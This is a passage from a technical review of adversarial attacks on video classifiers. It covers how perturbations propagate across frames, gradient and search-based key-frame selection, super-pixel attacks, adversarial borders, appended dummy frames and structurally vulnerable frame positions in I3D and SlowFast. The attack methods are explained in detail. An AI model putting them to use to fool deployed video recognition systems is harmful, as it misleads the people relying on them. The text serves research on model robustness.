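Adding the initial 1 gives 9 frames. The last layer's stride does not widen the window, but it spaces the outputs further apart, so the windows of neighbouring outputs have centres 1 · 2 · 2 = 4 frames apart. Away from the ends of the clip, each frame therefore falls in two or three windows, so strides make the network use some frames more than others. C3D has eight convolutional layers, all with filters of length 3, so the formula gives a window of at least 17 frames whatever the strides, which is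 more than the 16 frames in its clips.

An ordinary filter of this kind is centred on its time step, so in the three-layer example a changed frame can affect outputs centred up to 4 frames before or after it. But in a recurrent network that runs forward, a change in frame 30 cannot affect the state at frame 29. In either network, an attacker who has to leave the end of a clip unchanged can still affect what the network computes there by changing earlier frames.

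*Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2019) leaves the original frames clean and perturbs only two dummy frames added at the end, such as a black "thanks for watching" screen. With perturbations computed for each clip, the attack fooled an LSTM network on all of the attacked clips from UCF101 and HMDB-51. If the LSTM runs forward, the appended frames cannot have changed its states for earlier frames, so the 100% success rate does not depend on propagation into the clean clip. A network that takes its label from the last step, as Carreira and Zisserman's recurrent model did, would be especially vulnerable, because the final frames only have to overwrite its memory. Chen and colleagues also argue that a shared ending moves every clip closer to the boundary between classes, so the dummy frames may help the attack even before they are perturbed.

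Some newer networks use causal convolutions, whose filters cover only the current and earlier time steps. In *Immune2V*, Long, Kara and colleagues (2026) studied such a network, the encoder of Wan, a model that turns an image into a video. The encoder receives the image as the first frame, followed by empty frames. A standard perturbation of the image strongly changed the first part of the encoded video, but its effect fell steadily in the later parts, where the gradients also became negligible. When they instead optimised the perturbation against a target for every part of the encoded video, the effect stayed strong throughout. The receptive field limits which frames a change can reach, but the strength of the effect also depends on the weights, the other frames and the attacker's objective. Wan's input is unusual, however, because the empty frames leave the later windows almost entirely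 zeros.

There is more direct evidence that 3D classifiers do not simply average their frames. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, used 1,900 Kinetics-400 clips that all four of their networks classified correctly. They perturbed every frame with I-FGSM at a limit of 4 grey levels. Then they took one frame of the attacked clip, with its perturbation, and repeated it for the whole length of the clip. The table shows how often the networks still gave the correct label. (X3D is a small network derived from the fast pathway of SlowFast.)

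| Network | Attacked clip | One attacked frame repeated | One clean frame repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| SlowFast | 2.3% | 60.4% | 69.4% |
| ir-CSN | 8.3% | 52.9% | 62.3% |
| X3D | 1.8% | 45.9% | 67.4% |

The effect of a perturbation in one frame evidently depends on the frame's position and on the perturbations around it. I3D correctly classified 61.1% of the clips that repeated one attacked frame, not far below its result for a repeated clean frame. If the attack damaged each frame separately, most of these clips should have fooled the network. Randomly reordering the frames of the attacked clips also brought accuracy back above 50% for every network except X3D, whereas it would not have changed the output of a network that averages separate frames. Because every frame was perturbed, the experiment does not show how far the effect of a perturbed frame extends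 to clean ones.

### Attention can connect all frames in one layer

In a temporal attention layer, the output at each time step is a weighted sum over all the time steps:

zₛ = aₛ₁·v₁ + aₛ₂·v₂ + … + aₛT·v_T

The vector vₜ contains the content of frame t, and the weight aₛₜ depends on how well frame t matches the query at time step s. For each s, the weights add up to 1. A change in frame t can therefore affect every time step in a single layer, however far it is from frame t, unless the model blocks attention to later frames.

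Altering a frame changes the content it adds to the sum and may also increase its weight, which reduces the weights of the other frames. The layer computes the weights by exponentiating the frames' matching scores and dividing each result by their total. Suppose eight frames have equal scores, so that each has a weight of 12.5%. Raising one frame's score by 3 multiplies its exponential by about 20, which raises its weight to 74% and leaves under 4% for each of the others. In a plain average, the altered frame's weight would have stayed at 12.5%.

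Even when a model uses information from one frame to process later ones, a change in that frame may have little effect on them. Many models that follow an object through a video, for example, store features from the first frame and use them for the rest of the sequence. According to *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026), earlier attacks could erase the object from the first frame's output while leaving traces of it in the stored features, from which the model might recover the object later. A wrong output for one frame therefore does not guarantee that the information passed to later frames is equally wrong. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) reports that a perturbation computed on the first frame had a limited effect on SAM2, a model of this type, even though the attackers added it to all later frames too.

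### Tests with the first frames of a clip

Wei and colleagues tested propagation on 40-frame clips from UCF101. The networks they attacked label each frame as well as the whole clip, so they could check the labels of the clean frames. In four examples, they used a mask to restrict the perturbation to the first 8 frames, and the network still mislabelled the clean frames that followed. In one of the four clips, the network mislabelled 28 clean frames before labelling the last 4 correctly. Wei and colleagues conclude that the effect weakens with time and cannot continue forever, as a retention below 1 would suggest.

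They then used propagation to save computation, in the variant that perturbs the first N frames as a separate short clip. They tried N = 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 and chose 20 as the default. This is harder than applying a mask to the full clip, because the optimisation does not include the clean frames that follow. A perturbation that fools the network on 20 frames may fail once 20 more frames support the correct label.

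The time for one optimisation step is roughly proportional to the number of frames:

| Frames in the computation | Seconds per step | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.853 | 0.071 |
| 20 | 1.367 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.612 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.346 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

With the default of 20 frames, each step takes a little less than half as long as with 40. The total time saved also depends on how many steps the attack needs, which the paper does not report. The saving comes from processing a shorter clip, so an attacker would get it with any network that can be fooled by altering half the frames, with or without propagation.

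Wei and colleagues computed perturbations on the first 20 frames with each of four networks and tested them on all four. Three of the networks had a recurrent layer on top of the image network: one a plain recurrent layer, one an LSTM and one a GRU. The fourth averaged over the frames instead. In the table, each row gives the network used to compute the perturbations, and each column gives the network they were tested on.

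| Computed on | Tested on GRU | Tested on LSTM | Tested on plain RNN | Tested on pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 100% | 92.4% | 81.8% | 66.7% |
| LSTM | 97.1% | 100% | 84.1% | 76.8% |
| Plain RNN | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 71.0% |
| Pooling | 95.2% | 96.8% | 84.1% | 87.3% |

The white-box results are on the diagonal. Wei and colleagues attribute the low rates in the pooling column to the lack of memory, which keeps a change in one frame from affecting the others. They also conclude that the LSTM and GRU are easier to attack than the plain network because they retain information for longer. When the perturbations came from another network, the average rates were 94.8% for the LSTM, 95.8% for the GRU, 83.3% for the plain network and 71.5% for pooling. This order fits their explanation.

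### The pooling network fails too

The white-box attack fooled the pooling network on 87.3% of the clips. Propagation cannot have contributed, because this network has no memory and its output for a clean frame does not depend on any other frame. The attacker had changed half of the clip, and averaging gives the wrong label if the altered half supports it more strongly than the clean half supports the right one. A fooling rate of 95% or 100% for a recurrent network under the same conditions therefore does not prove propagation, since most of it might also come from averaging. The same caution applies to video-language models that average the features of several frames.

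The bottom row of the table strengthens the objection. Perturbations computed on the pooling network, which has no memory, also fooled the recurrent networks, the LSTM on 96.8% of clips and the GRU on 95.2%. Much of the damage probably occurs in the image network, before the recurrent layer.

The same row also gives some support for propagation. If memory made no difference, these perturbations should have worked about equally well on all four networks, or best on the pooling network, which they were made for. They worked better on the LSTM and GRU than on the pooling network, by 9.5 and 7.9 percentage points. Memory could explain the gap by carrying the wrong evidence into the clean half of the clip, but so could other differences between the networks, such as lower confidence on clean clips. The plain recurrent network also has memory, yet it was slightly harder to fool than the pooling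 network.

These comparisons also rest on few clips. Wei and colleagues do not give the number, but the percentages in the four rows match whole numbers of clips out of 66, 69, 62 and 63. If those are the totals, the gap between 84.1% and 87.3% in the bottom row is two clips, and the white-box attack on the plain network, which succeeded 95.2% of the time, failed on three. With about 63 clips, a measured rate of 85% has a margin of error of roughly 9 points. The totals may differ because each row contains only the clips that its own network classified correctly. The other networks could then have misclassified some of those clips before the attack, which would inflate the transfer rates.

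Attacks on a single frame are a better test because one frame contributes little to the average. When Wei and colleagues changed only the first of 40 frames, they fooled a recurrent network on 59.7% of clips. The outputs of an LSTM lie between −1 and 1, so if only the output at the altered frame had changed, no number in the average over 40 frames could have moved by more than 0.05. Such a small change seems unlikely to mislead the network on more than half of the clips. The study lacks the same attack on the pooling network as a control. A low success rate there would have separated the two explanations much more clearly than the attack on 20 frames did.

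That comparison would be fairly even, because recurrence adds little to accuracy on UCF101. Donahue and colleagues compared LRCN with a version that classified single frames and averaged the results. On colour frames, LRCN reached 68.2% and the single-frame version 67.4%. A recurrent layer can therefore let an attacker affect later frames while hardly improving accuracy on colour video.

### What the labels of single frames add

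The label of a whole clip reflects both the direct effect of the perturbed frames and any effect that propagates to clean frames, but the label of a single clean frame can isolate propagation. For example, an attack on frames 1 to 8 leaves the pixels of frame 30 unchanged. If the network labels frame 30 correctly in the clean clip but wrongly in the attacked one, the attack must have affected it through the hidden state. This cannot happen in a network that processes each frame separately.

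The four clips with 32 clean frames are therefore better evidence of propagation than the fooling rates in the transfer table, even though one of them recovered at the end. They show that the effect exists and can last for more than 20 frames, but not how common it is, because Wei and colleagues chose the examples and did not count mislabelled clean frames over the test set. The predicted label changes only when another label overtakes it, so an effect that weakens steadily can look like 28 frames of complete success followed by a sudden recovery. Plotting the probability of the correct label against the distance from the last altered frame, for all test clips, would show directly how much of the effect remains at each distance.

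## Key frames and key pixels: choosing where to perturb

An early frame can influence a recurrent network far more than a late one, and the temporal stride of a 3D convolutional network can also make some frames matter more than others. An attacker who may change only a few frames therefore has to choose which ones. There are 91,390 ways to choose 4 frames out of 40, so trying them all is rarely practical. Researchers use "key frame" to mean a frame they select because the model's output depends strongly on it, which differs from the term's meaning in video compression. White-box attackers have looked for key frames with gradients or by searching a limited number of sets. Some have also selected pixels within a frame this way, and others have avoided the choice by adding a border or extra frames to the video.

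### What the gradient predicts

When every colour value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, as in FGSM, each adds about ε times its absolute gradient to the loss J. Let mₜ, the gradient mass of frame t, be the sum of the absolute gradients in that frame. Perturbing a set S of frames gives:

rise in J ≈ ε · (sum of mₜ over the frames t in S)

No term in this formula links one frame to another, so as long as the formula holds, the best four frames are the four with the largest masses. The attacker can then replace 91,390 trials with one gradient computation and a sort.

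The minimum number of frames an attack must perturb depends on how unevenly the gradient is distributed across frames as well as on how large it is. For example, suppose two 16-frame clips both have a total gradient mass of 20. In the first, one frame has a mass of 5 and the other fifteen have a mass of 1 each. In the second, every frame has a mass of 1.25. If the units are chosen so that ε is 1, and the label changes once the loss has risen by 5, the attacker needs one frame in the first clip and four in the second.

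The ranking also depends on how the attacker measures the size of the perturbation. Suppose frame A has a gradient of 1 at each of 100 colour values, and frame B has a gradient of 20 at a single value and zero elsewhere. If each value can change by at most ε, the largest possible rise is 100ε for A and 20ε for B. If the Euclidean length of a frame's perturbation is at most r, the largest possible rise is r times the length of the gradient, which is 10r for A and 20r for B. An ℓ2,1 penalty uses Euclidean lengths, so it would favour B.

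The formula is accurate only near the clean clip, because the gradient changes as the perturbation grows. A frame that ranked third at the start may rank first after fifty steps.

### Gradient weights and a threshold

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Adversarial Attack for Video via Gradient-Based Keyframe Selection*, attacked C3D and LRCN with 16-frame clips. They compute gradients at the feature maps that the convolutional layers produce, not at the pixels. They took this idea from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to show which parts of an image a network relied on. In LRCN, where the image network processes each frame separately, the weight of frame k is:

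wₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂sₖᵢⱼ

Here y is the score of the predicted label and sₖᵢⱼ is the value at position (i, j) in the feature map of frame k. In C3D, a feature map covers several frames, so a frame's weight is the average over the maps that cover it.

The attacker then adds frames in descending order of weight until their combined weight reaches a threshold b. This threshold only makes sense if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, but Xu and colleagues don't describe the scaling step. With b at 0.3 and weights proportional to the masses in the example above, the rule would select two frames in the uneven clip (25% plus 5%) and five in the even one (6.25% each). With a larger b, the attack perturbs more frames, so it tends to need fewer steps but a larger total perturbation. Xu and colleagues used a grid search to choose 0.3 for untargeted attacks and 0.4 for targeted ones.

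The weight adds the gradients with their signs, so it can differ from the gradient mass. If half the values in a frame have a gradient of +1 and half have −1, the weight is zero, even though an attacker could exploit every value.

To compute the perturbation, Xu and colleagues use a mask and the ℓ2,1 norm, but never optimise the loss and the norm together. While the network still gives the correct label, they change the perturbation only to mislead it. Once the label is wrong, they only shrink the perturbation. They compared their selection with fixed frames, following Wei and colleagues' 2018 attack, and with frame differencing, which picks the frames that differ most from their neighbours. They used one correctly classified video from each class. All the attacks eventually succeeded, so the comparison rests on the number of steps and the size of the perturbation. These are the untargeted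 results:

| Network and dataset | Steps, gradient | Steps, fixed | Steps, differencing | MAP, gradient | MAP, fixed | MAP, differencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF101 | 114 | 144 | 163 | 0.099 | 0.138 | 0.139 |
| LRCN, UCF101 | 35 | 51 | 57 | 0.057 | 0.085 | 0.083 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 132 | 177 | 181 | 0.103 | 0.140 | 0.134 |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 28 | 44 | 49 | 0.045 | 0.075 | 0.073 |

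Gradient selection needed 21% to 37% fewer steps than fixed frames. Its advantage was clearest when the attack had few steps. On C3D and HMDB-51, its fooling rate after 40 steps was 27.5 percentage points higher. Differencing needed more steps than fixed frames in every row, so strong movement is a poor guide to what the network relies on. In targeted attacks, gradient selection needed 5% to 28% fewer steps. Xu and colleagues suggest that the important frames change during these longer attacks, while their method chooses frames only once, on the clean clip.

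They also report a "sparse rate" of 80–82% for their untargeted attacks and 75% for fixed frames. This must be the share of clean frames, although they define it as the share of perturbed ones. When 16 non-negative weights add up to 1, the five largest add up to at least 5/16 (0.3125), so a threshold of 0.3 selects at most five frames, or 31%. The rate also falls to 72–75% for targeted attacks, even though their higher threshold selects more frames. If the rates are clean shares, the untargeted attack changed about three frames per clip and the fixed selection changed four.

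MAP is averaged over the whole video, so changing fewer frames lowers it even if the perturbation in each changed frame is just as strong. On UCF101 with C3D, gradient selection lowered MAP by 28%, but it also changed 28% fewer frames (18% of the clip instead of 25%). Dividing MAP by the share of changed frames gives 0.55 for both methods, so the reduction came entirely from changing fewer frames. On HMDB-51 with LRCN, the same calculation shows that gradient selection also made the perturbation about 26% weaker per changed frame.

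### Gradients through optical flow

A model that works on optical flow adds a step between the colour frames and the classifier. Inkawhich and colleagues attacked such models in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*. According to Wei, Chen and colleagues, they used FGSM and its iterative version, and computed the flow with FlowNet2, a neural network for that task. Because FlowNet2 is differentiable, the chain rule carries the gradient from the classifier through the flow images to the colour frames. If uₜ is the flow from frame t to frame t+1, a frame in the middle of the clip receives gradient along two routes:

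∂J/∂xₜ = (∂J/∂uₜ₋₁)(∂uₜ₋₁/∂xₜ) + (∂J/∂uₜ)(∂uₜ/∂xₜ)

A stack of ten flow images comes from eleven colour frames. Each of the nine middle frames affects two flow images, while the first and last frames affect only one each. If the gradients through the flow images are about equally strong and do not cancel, a middle frame has up to twice the gradient mass of an end frame, whatever the video shows.

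Inkawhich and colleagues' attack seems to leave some frames unchanged. They measure sparsity by the share of frames changed, which would be of little use if the attack always changed every frame. Wei, Chen and colleagues, however, describe it as an attack on all frames.

### Searching among sets of frames

Ranking frames by gradient takes little computation, but it considers only the first step of a long attack. An attacker can instead run the attack on several sets of frames and compare the outcomes. DeepSAVA, which Ronghui Mu and colleagues describe in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, does this. In each round, the program selects a mask that marks the frames to change, uses Adam to compute a perturbation for them and records the final loss. Bayesian optimisation, a search method for problems where each trial takes a lot of computation, then uses the recorded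 losses to find the mask with the greatest expected improvement over the best one so far. After a fixed number of rounds, the attack uses the mask with the best result.

The perturbation has two parts. One is additive noise, as in the other attacks. The other is a spatial transformation, which moves every pixel a small distance given by its own displacement vector. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change some colour values by a hundred grey levels or more, so MAP or the ℓ2,1 norm would count it as a large change, while a viewer sees a slight wobble. Mu and colleagues therefore measure distance with the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small regions and equals 1 for identical pictures. With X̂ for the attacked clip, they minimise:

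λ(1 − SSIM(X̂, X)) − ℓ(y, F(X̂))

Some experiments also use a hard limit, such as a similarity of at least 0.96. The spatial transformation reportedly survives brief video compression, while additive noise may disappear.

How much the search helped depended on the network. For attacks on one frame of 40, Mu and colleagues compared the frame chosen by the search with the first frame. Using the chosen frame raised the fooling rate on I3D from 47.6% to 99.9%, but by only 1 point on an LSTM network and 1.5 points on Inception-v3, an image network that classifies frames separately. On the LSTM network the search mostly picked early frames, so the first frame was already a good choice, as expected from propagation. On the convolutional networks the best position varied. Because the search makes several attempts on each clip and keeps the best, the I3D result shows that nearly every clip had at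 least one vulnerable frame, but not that a well-chosen rule would find it.

To check the search, Mu and colleagues attacked every frame of 100 videos in turn. This gave the same fooling rates as the search on all three networks but took 70.4 seconds per video instead of 16.1. On the LSTM network, the search reached a slightly worse average loss (0.21 against 0.27), so it did not always find the best frame. At about 1.8 seconds per attack, testing all 91,390 sets of four frames would take roughly 45 hours for one video.

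### Key pixels

Within a key frame, an attacker can choose to change only the most influential pixels, but must then change each one more. For simplicity, this example treats each pixel as a single number. If each of the 50,176 pixels in a frame raises the loss by 0.0001 per grey level, changing them all by one level raises the loss by about 5. To get the same rise from 200 of these pixels, the attacker would have to change each by 250 levels, nearly the whole range from black to white. If the 200 best pixels have gradients ten times as large, 25 levels are enough. An attack on a few pixels therefore relies on a very uneven gradient, and its large changes make the first-order formula less reliable.

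*Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks via Superpixel-Based Jacobian Computation* (2022) describes an attack that selects frames and pixels together. It first groups neighbouring pixels that look alike into super-pixels, so that it needs one derivative per group instead of one per pixel. It then steers the clip toward a particular wrong label. In an untargeted attack, this is the label that the model can reach with the lowest loss. Each round has four steps:

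1. Compute how each super-pixel affects the score of every label.
2. Give a super-pixel a positive saliency only if raising its value raises the score of the wrong label and lowers the others. (The text is clear about this, although the printed formula has the opposite sign for the other labels.)
3. Add up the saliencies in each frame, and take the frame with the largest sum as the key frame of this round.
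4. Change n pixels from its n most salient super-pixels by 3% of the frame's brightness range.

If the chosen pixels reach the brightest or darkest value in their frame, the algorithm doubles n. It stops when the label changes or after 800 rounds. The white-box results for 16-frame clips were:

| Network and dataset | Fooling rate | Pixels changed | Frames changed | Seconds per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
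| C3D, UCF101 | 100% | 212 | 12 of 16 | 30 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 96% | 800 | 14 of 16 | 124 |
| LRCN, UCF101 | 100% | 187 | 10 of 16 | 27 |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 100% | 171 | 8 of 16 | 33 |

The white-box attack in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks via Superpixel-Based Jacobian Computation* changed very few pixels but at least half of the frames, although the paper criticises earlier sparse attacks for changing nearly half. The changes spread across frames because each round can select a new key frame. In a comparison on LRCN, the 2018 attack by Wei and colleagues left exactly the same share of frames clean. That attack uses a mask to set how many frames it perturbs, so the match probably reflects a choice of settings.

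Super-pixels made the attack faster but less sparse. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks via Superpixel-Based Jacobian Computation* reports that an attack on LRCN without them took 75 seconds on UCF101 and 128 seconds on HMDB-51, but changed only about a fifth as many pixels. Pixels in the same super-pixel differ in influence, so some of the changes are wasted.

The strength of these changes is harder to judge. MAP is defined as an average over the whole clip, but the value reported for LRCN on UCF101, 1.23, is too high for that. Only 0.107% of the pixels were changed, so even if all three colours of each changed pixel moved by the full 255 levels, the summed changes would average about 0.8 over all pixels. Some changes could appear as visible specks, since a chosen pixel may go all the way to the brightest or darkest value in its frame.

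### Frames that act together

Haghjooei and Rezghi (2025), in *TenAd*, object that scoring frames individually ignores how they act together. They direct this at two black-box attacks "and similar approaches". Wei, Chen and colleagues rank frames by leaving out one at a time, and Yan and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The objection applies just as well to white-box attackers who rank frames by a gradient computed once. A more accurate formula for the loss has a second-order part:

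rise in J ≈ Σₜ gₜ·δₜ + ½ Σₛ Σₜ δₛᵀHₛₜδₜ

Here gₜ and δₜ are the gradient and the perturbation of frame t, and Hₛₜ describes how a change in frame t alters the gradient at frame s. The terms in which s and t differ are the interactions between frames, and a first-order ranking drops them. An invented example shows how this can mislead an attacker who needs a rise of 5 and may change two frames:

| Frames changed | Rise in the loss |
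|---|---|
| A | 3.0 |
| B | 2.8 |
| C | 2.0 |
| A and B | 3.8 |
| A and C | 5.0 |

A and B might be neighbours that give the network the same evidence, so attacking B adds little once A has changed. Ranking by individual scores would still select A and B, and the attack would fail, although attacking A and C would have succeeded.

Attackers can catch some of these cases without searching all the sets. If they recompute the scores after changing A, frame B adds only 0.8 and C adds 2.0, so they choose C. The super-pixel attack does this by computing new derivatives in every round. Wei, Chen and colleagues rank frames individually, but then remove them one at a time and test whether the remaining set still works, so Haghjooei and Rezghi's statement that this attack only assesses frames individually is too strong. Yan and colleagues reward their selection network for the result of the attack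 on the whole set and for choosing dissimilar frames. However, the network draws each frame independently, so it cannot directly represent a rule such as "A or B, but not both".

Rescoring still misses pairs of frames that achieve little separately but a lot together. A search over whole sets of frames, like DeepSAVA's, can find such pairs, so it answers the objection most directly, although it came four years earlier. The evidence that it helps is weak. When Mu and colleagues perturbed four frames of each clip on the LSTM network, the search reached a fooling rate of 93.5%, compared with 93.0% for simply using the first four frames, a difference well within the margin of error. The large gain on I3D came from attacks on one frame, where perturbed frames cannot interact. The objection is right in principle, but these results do not show how much attackers lose by ignoring it.

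Haghjooei and Rezghi skip selection and perturb every frame. They build the perturbation by multiplying four lists of numbers, one each for width, height, colour and time. For a clip of 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, they have to find only 243 numbers instead of 602,112. Every frame gets the same pattern, and the time list sets how strongly it appears in each.

### Adding pixels instead of choosing them

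Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, add a thin border around the original picture without changing it. The border is universal, meaning it has the same pixels in every frame of every video. They train it much like a network, adding the current border to the training clips and adjusting its pixels to lower the probability of the correct label. The pixels can be any colour, so a viewer can easily see the border, but it does not flicker or cover any of the action.

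They tested the attack on a 3D convolutional network that takes 16-frame clips of 112 by 112 pixels from UCF101. The network classified 85.95% of the validation clips correctly without a border. With one, its accuracy was:

| Border width | Share of the enlarged frame | Trained border | Random border | Black border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 3.5% | 65.77% | 82.57% | 84.94% |
| 2 pixels | 6.8% | 22.12% | 80.53% | 84.73% |
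| 3 pixels | 9.9% | 9.45% | 81.11% | 84.75% |
| 4 pixels | 12.9% | 2.05% | 79.74% | 84.59% |

The random and black borders serve as controls, showing that the border's content causes the errors rather than its presence. With a width of 4, the trained border made the network misclassify at least 97.6% of the clips that it had classified correctly. This is a high rate for a universal attack that changes no original pixel, but the attack is not sparse in time, since the border appears in all 16 frames. The border's position is fixed and does not depend on the gradient at the original pixels. For still images, Żołna and colleagues also produced Grad-CAM maps, in which the regions that most influenced the network moved from the object to the edges.

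Chen and colleagues applied the same principle to time with their perturbed dummy frames at the end of the video. Their clips had 24 frames before the attack and 28 afterwards, of which two were perturbed. They attacked six networks on 500 test videos and compared the method with perturbing the original frames. In untargeted attacks on single UCF101 clips, the dummy frames fooled the networks on 95.1% to 100% of clips. Targeted and universal attacks gave much less even results on UCF101:

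| Network | Targeted, dummy frames | Targeted, original frames | Universal, dummy frames | Universal, original frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D (ResNet) | 97.7% | 97.6% | 98.1% | 95.4% |
| I3D (Inception) | 27.4% | 84.6% | 69.3% | 2.6% |
| LSTM network | 53.2% | 61.6% | 47.1% | 18.1% |
| C3D | 83.8% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| ResNet3D | 98.1% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 45.2% |
| P3D | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 20.7% |

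Dummy frames worked as well as or better than original frames for universal attacks on UCF101, but were often worse for reaching a chosen label. Chen and colleagues attribute both results to the shared frames restricting the perturbation. Every clip ends with the same picture, so the changes that work for different clips are more alike and cancel less when the attacker combines them. The restriction also makes it harder to steer a clip toward a chosen label. They present this explanation as an assumption and illustrate it with a diagram, but don't test it. There are also exceptions. On HMDB-51, the universal attack fooled the Inception version of I3D on only 2.3% of clips, and on the LSTM network dummy frames did worse than original frames (45.7% against 69.6%).

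Dummy frames also improved transfer to networks the attacker had not used. Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on five of the six networks and tested them on the sixth. The fooling rate rose from 15.4% to 59.0% on P3D and from 0% to 39.5% on the ResNet version of I3D, but only from 0% to 2.0% on the Inception version. They also restricted the perturbation to a square within the dummy frame. Fooling rates fell slowly as the square shrank to half the frame's area, and much faster when it shrank to a fifth.

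An attacker who appends frames does not have to find out which original frames matter, but the attack works only if the model samples the new ones. A model that samples 16 frames evenly from a ten-second video at 25 frames per second takes about one frame in sixteen, so it could easily skip two appended frames. The attacker would have to append more frames or know which frames the model samples.

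## Why a single frame can be enough: temporal stride and uneven use of frames

A 3D convolutional network can receive every frame of a clip and still use some frames much more than others. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang and colleagues measured this by attacking one frame position at a time. Wei and colleagues' 2018 attack relied on recurrent memory, so Hwang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in how newer convolutional networks handle time. They called these weaknesses structural vulnerability.

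The experiment used 32-frame clips from ten randomly chosen test videos in each of the 400 Kinetics-400 classes. Each attack used I-FGSM to perturb only one frame, and the attacks covered all 32 frame positions with limits of 2 to 16 grey levels. The 4,000 videos allowed up to 128,000 attacks per network at each limit. The three pretrained networks, I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, came from MMAction2, an open-source library from OpenMMLab.

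| Network | Vulnerable frames | Most vulnerable frame |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23, 27, 31 | 31 |
| SlowFast | 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25, 29 | 29 |
| ir-CSN | all, with fairly small differences | 1 |

The pattern was the same at every limit. With a limit of 16 grey levels, an attack on the most vulnerable frame fooled each network on at least 97% of clips.

The rates are averages over thousands of videos of different actions, so the content of the videos cannot explain a peak at every fourth frame. These positions therefore differ from the key frames in the previous section, which depended on the clip. An attacker who knows the network can choose one of these positions without searching for a frame.

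Hwang and colleagues repeated the test with random noise of up to 64 grey levels in place of a computed perturbation. The noise fooled the networks on at most about 12% of clips, but 100 clips were enough to identify each network's most vulnerable frame. Because random noise does not depend on gradients, the peaks cannot come merely from I-FGSM getting poor gradients at the other positions.

### Working out the vulnerable frames of I3D

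The first layer of this version of I3D has filters that cover 5 frames and move 2 frames between outputs (a temporal stride of 2). A pooling layer follows, also with a temporal stride of 2. Together they reduce 32 frames to 8 time steps.

The frames that each of these 8 steps covers also depend on the padding, the number of zero-filled frames that the layer adds at each end of the clip. MMAction2's *Source code for mmaction.models.backbones.resnet3d* sets the padding for a filter of length k to (k − 1)/2, rounded down, or 2 frames for a filter of length 5. Step j of the first layer then covers frames 2j − 3 to 2j + 1. Step 1 covers two padding frames and frames 1 to 3, step 2 covers frames 1 to 5, and step 3 covers frames 3 to 7.

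The pooling layer takes the largest value in a small area of the picture, but along the time axis it covers only one step. It therefore keeps steps 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15 and discards the others. If m numbers the retained steps from 1 to 8, step m covers frames 4m − 5 to 4m − 1:

| Retained step | Frames covered | Frame in the fifth position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | padding, padding, 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
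| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 11 |
| … | … | … |
| 8 | 27, 28, 29, 30, 31 | 31 |

Hwang and colleagues measured the average size of the filter's trained weights at its five positions as 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. The fifth position has 59% of the total, and it falls on frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31, which are exactly the eight vulnerable frames. Without padding, the fifth position would have fallen on frames 5, 9, 13 and so on, and the filter would have taken only 7 steps.

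The same calculation shows how strongly each frame enters the network:

| Frames | Position in the filter | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, …, 27 | fifth, and first in the next window | 0.10 and 0.01 |
| 31 | fifth | 0.10 |
| 2, 6, …, 30 | fourth | 0.03 |
| 1, 5, …, 29 | third | 0.02 |
| 4, 8, …, 28 | second | 0.01 |
| 32 | none | 0 |

Larger weights in the first layer generally give a frame a larger gradient mass. The table is only a rough guide to gradient mass, because an average weight leaves out signs and the effects of later layers.

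Frames 3 to 27 in the first row also fall into two windows each, so even with equal weights they would have twice the total weight of the other frames. Frame 31 helps to separate the effect of this overlap from that of the uneven weights. It falls into only one window, like an ordinary frame, but has the fifth position there. If the overlap caused the vulnerability, frame 31 should be no easier to attack than frame 30. But it was the most vulnerable frame, so the uneven weights probably matter more than the overlap. The weights do not explain why frame 31 was more vulnerable than frame 27, which has slightly more total weight.

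The calculation also predicts that perturbing frame 32 has no effect on this network, and that the fooling rates of the remaining frames follow the order of their weights. Hwang and colleagues do not discuss either prediction. Testing both would be a good check on the explanation, which was not built to fit those results.

Frame 5 shows the effect of the pooling layer. The first layer uses frame 5 in the fifth position of step 2, the third position of step 3 and the first position of step 4. Of these steps, pooling keeps only step 3, so frame 5 loses its strongest connection to the rest of the network. If the pooling layer kept every step, the fifth position would fall on every odd frame from 3 to 31.

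The uneven weights apparently developed during training on video. The library builds I3D by inflating an image network, as OpenMMLab's code for the current version does, so all five positions start with identical weights. The design doesn't favour the fifth position, and another training run might give more weight to a different one.

### SlowFast and the frames that both pathways receive

In the SlowFast network that Hwang and colleagues attacked, the fast pathway receives all 32 frames and the slow pathway receives every fourth. In OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmaction.models.backbones.resnet3d_slowfast*, simple subsampling selects the slow pathway's frames, which are frames 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29, again exactly the vulnerable ones. Hwang and colleagues conclude that frames are vulnerable when both pathways use them, while a perturbation in any other frame can enter only through the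 fast pathway.

But the fast pathway receives every frame, so every frame the slow pathway receives goes to both. The data therefore cannot show whether the attack needs both pathways or works through the slow one alone. The slow pathway has eight times as many channels as the fast one, and Feichtenhofer and colleagues designed it to focus more on spatial content and meaning. It also receives only 8 frames, so a single altered frame is an eighth of its input.

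A researcher could distinguish these possibilities without retraining the network by giving the perturbed clip to one pathway and the clean clip to the other. If the weakness comes from the slow pathway alone, perturbing only that pathway's input should fool the network nearly as often as perturbing both inputs.

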